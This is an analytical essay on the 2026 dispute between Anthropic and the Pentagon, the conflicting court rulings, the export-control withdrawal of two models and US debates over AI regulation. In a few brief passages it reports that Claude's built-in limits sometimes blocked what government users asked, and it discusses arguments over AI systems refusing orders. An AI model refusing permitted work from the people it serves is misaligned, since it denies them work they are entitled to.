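On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Biden had used the same Act to make developers share their safety tests.

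Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He was using a power that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems, but his ban would have extended to a contractor's office software.

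Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the government's reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had demanded an "approval role" in operations, and that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that its leaders had questioned Claude's use in an operation already under way. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, based on media reports in the court record, as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

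### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin ruled first, on 26 March, suspending the label challenged in her court and Trump's order to the agencies. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (Fortune, 2026). If the department was worried about the chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026).

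In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The government no longer disputed this, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in public. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" and ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing, and exceeded its authority under a law aimed at an "adversary" who might sabotage equipment.

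The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the second law, passed in 2018. In April it refused to suspend that label while the country was at war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military supplies. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

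The majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use. The question, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no hidden switch, but it trains its values into each new version, and the military cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. This is a better argument than Michael's. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the limits inside Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one of these cases, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

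Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She thought the law allowed such a designation only in cases of deception, and Anthropic had been open about its limits. She also said Anthropic's successor would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...".

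The courts could disagree about the label because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law before her. It is harder for both to be right about free speech. Lin noted that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. The majority held that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. That refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It doesn't explain why the agency that regulates housing finance had to stop, or why Hegseth tried to forbid contractors to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military, whereas a wish to make an example of the company explains both.

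The label under the 2018 law therefore still keeps Claude out of the military's supply chain, while Lin's ruling against the other label and the wider ban stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the judges to agree because they had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

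Lin's comparison with Orwell fits only the redefinition of disagreement as sabotage, because Anthropic could sue, win, and go on criticising the government. By April its managers were at the White House discussing how agencies might use its newest model, Mythos. Still, the harm was large and quick. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the label meant for them, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect.

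### Who should have the last word

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought the government's reaction was predictable. In the core of his argument, quoted by Gruber (2026), Thompson says that international law is a matter of power and that some weapons change what the powerful can do, which is why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. He argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had every reason to destroy it. In his view, an AI company should expect the same to the extent that AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons.

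Amodei had invited the comparison in January, when he likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The journalist Derek Thompson asked in an interview why private companies should build AI at all if it is like a nuclear weapon. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Ben Thompson meant his own argument as a description, did not endorse the Pentagon's conduct, and was critical of the administration's approach to digital surveillance.

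The comparison between Claude and a nuclear bomb fits only half of what happened. A government that thought Claude was like a bomb would want to own it, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was a step in that direction. He chose his other threat instead, which removed Claude from the government's own use and left it with the company. The nuclear precedent also supports Hegseth less than it appears to. The United States took control of bomb material through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress debated for months and which applied to everyone. The comparison is a reason for Congress to legislate on powerful AI, but it doesn't justify a cabinet secretary punishing one supplier.

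Hegseth's own argument was about democracy. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military and said that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agrees with Lin that officials should not be able to end a court case just by invoking national security, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful uses.

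That is a reasonable ground for changing suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. A supplier that states its terms openly and lets the customer leave has not overruled an elected government. The charge would be stronger if every leading developer had refused, because a few executives would then have been setting the country's surveillance policy. But Anthropic could refuse only on its own behalf, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

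Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan as a White House adviser in 2025, accepted that the Pentagon could cancel the contract. He objected to the attempt to ruin a company for declining to sell on the government's terms, which he saw as an attack on private property. Dwarkesh Patel, whose worry about vague safety laws came from this dispute, made a similar distinction on his podcast. He compared Claude with Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, because Musk could cut off an army that relied on it. Patel accepted that a government might refuse to depend on such a supplier.

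Patel replied to Thompson that AI is much more like industrialisation, which changed every business in the country, than like a bomb. Factories can make weapons, but that never gave the government the right to seize any factory it liked. His other examples, which StationLM lists in its summary of the episode, concern the word "lawful". Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government had been collecting the phone records of most Americans under its own secret reading of the law. A promise to do only what is lawful therefore depends on who interprets the law, and Parnell's assurance did not settle the matter. Patel also cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983, against procedure, that an alarm about American missiles was false. If officials can punish any supplier whose system might refuse an order, only a person will be able to refuse as Petrov did, and there will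 be fewer people in the chain of command.

The dispute split people who usually agree about big government. The libertarian Cato Institute and three other groups joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting Anthropic. Ball and Patel signed another brief, and employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's competitors, filed a third. Thayer's was the only outside brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit's record.

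### Licensing without a licence

In the second, shorter dispute, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, after officials learned of a way around the safeguards on one of them. Export law normally governs what foreigners may receive, but American customers lost access too. Anthropic was able to restore the models on 1 July.

The same month, Trump signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

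Biden's critics had predicted something like this, and the comparison is worth making in detail.

| | Biden's 2023 order | What Andreessen said Biden's officials planned | Practice since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers of the most powerful models share safety test results | Full government control of a few companies | Government may examine top models up to 30 days early |
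| Power to stop a model | None | Officials decide who may compete | Two models withdrawn for 19 days under export law |
| Number of companies | No limit | Two or three | No limit |
| Rules open to the public | Yes | No | The order is public, but officials were withholding details of the framework in early November |

Trump's officials have not tried to choose which companies may exist, so the worst part of Andreessen's story has not come true under either president. But they have gone well beyond the order Trump revoked in exerting power over individual models. Companies can hardly treat a scheme as voluntary after watching the same government remove a rival's products and blacklist the rival.

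Ball had worked for this administration, but he objected in *Leviathan Waking*, an essay on his site Hyperdimensional. The people who had warned most loudly about Biden were now much closer to power. Andreessen's firm was advising the White House. David Sacks, who in 2026 still endorsed Andreessen's account of the Biden meetings, directed his warnings about centralised control at Anthropic.

The framework and the withdrawal constrained a few large companies and did not resemble a surveillance state. Nobody has shown that officials used them to change a model's output about politics. Their weakness is that they are hard to contest. Anthropic won its first court victory over the Pentagon 17 days after it sued, which was exceptionally fast. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, so even at that speed a judge could barely have ruled before it ended. A company that is only asked to delay a release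 has no order to challenge, and voters can't judge a framework whose details officials keep secret.

### The argument over slowing down

Amodei's call in September for AI companies to slow down together combined the two fears in one argument. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, while Trump called the proposal a conspiracy that only China would welcome. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted an outright pause. In December 2025 he had already demanded a national halt to new data centres so that democratic government could catch up with the technology.

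Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In November Amodei outlined stronger rules, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

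Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture. The charge fits the plan's risk assessments and resident evaluators better than its waiting period. The assessments and evaluators would cost a large company roughly as much as a small one, so without exemptions they would favour the largest. The waiting period would mostly hold back the leading companies while their rivals caught up. A company that produced a much stronger model twice a year would have to keep its best model out of its own research for 120 to 180 days a year.

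Sacks's other warning, that AI is too powerful to centralise, applies more strongly to the power to block training. Amodei would give that power to a government that had called his company a saboteur eight months earlier. He can answer that a law is better than the improvised powers officials already use, and the October draft shows how. An official who had to convince a judge could not have removed two models on 12 June without first proving the danger. But this answer works only if the new law replaces the old powers. If Congress required a judge's approval to block a model but left export controls as they are, officials would keep using them.

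The Daily Wire's comparison of Sanders's pause to India's "License Raj" is a poor fit. Indian officials decided permits case by case and so had favours to trade, whereas a pause that applies to everyone leaves officials little to bargain with. Such a pause resembles the general bans that Hayek accepted. It becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, because the number of chips needed for training would keep falling, which would undermine the pause as it would MIRI's treaty. Somebody would also have to decide when the pause was over, and Congress would be wise to name that body in the law.

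Neither proposal would directly affect what people may believe or say in private. Amodei's evaluators would inspect a few companies, but a badly drafted law could also let them read customers' conversations, as critics of Plan A feared. A later Congress could repeal either measure, and the companies could afford to challenge both in court.

### Who changed sides

Several people's positions in 2026 are hard to reconcile with their earlier ones. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but Altman backed a collective slowdown in 2026. Trump had condemned Biden for using emergency powers on AI companies, but his own defence secretary then threatened one with the statute Biden had used. Musk's position changed less than it seemed to, because he had supported SB 1047.

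Changing one's mind is not a fault, and Altman can point out that AI was far more capable in late 2026 than in 2024. That is a weaker excuse for Trump. He said that AI needed a strong president, not that stronger AI called for stronger law, and he kept the discretion that his supporters had feared in Biden's hands. Cato, Ball and Patel ended the year with more credibility on tyranny than most, because they objected to coercion by a government other than Biden's. Amodei's two positions can also fit together, as the fire-chief comparison that Rob Wiblin used in March suggests, provided the law he wants has limits that a court can enforce.

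The events of 2026 supported one part of the case against regulation better than the rest. Officials stretched vague security laws to punish a company, much as Patel and Chau had feared, though they didn't need an AI law to do it. Nothing that happened suggested a move towards inspecting laptops. The episodes suggest that the danger comes from officials' discretion over a few large companies, which a careless licensing law would increase and a careful one could reduce.

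There is less evidence about unregulated state use of AI, because no mass surveillance programme run on Claude or a rival model has become public. But the Pentagon insisted on removing the contract terms that forbade one, and punished Anthropic, the only supplier known to have refused. The remaining limit is existing law as the government interprets it, which still lets agencies buy much of the data they would need. If Congress had banned such surveillance outright, the word "lawful" in the clause would have excluded it, and Amodei would have had one fewer reason to refuse.
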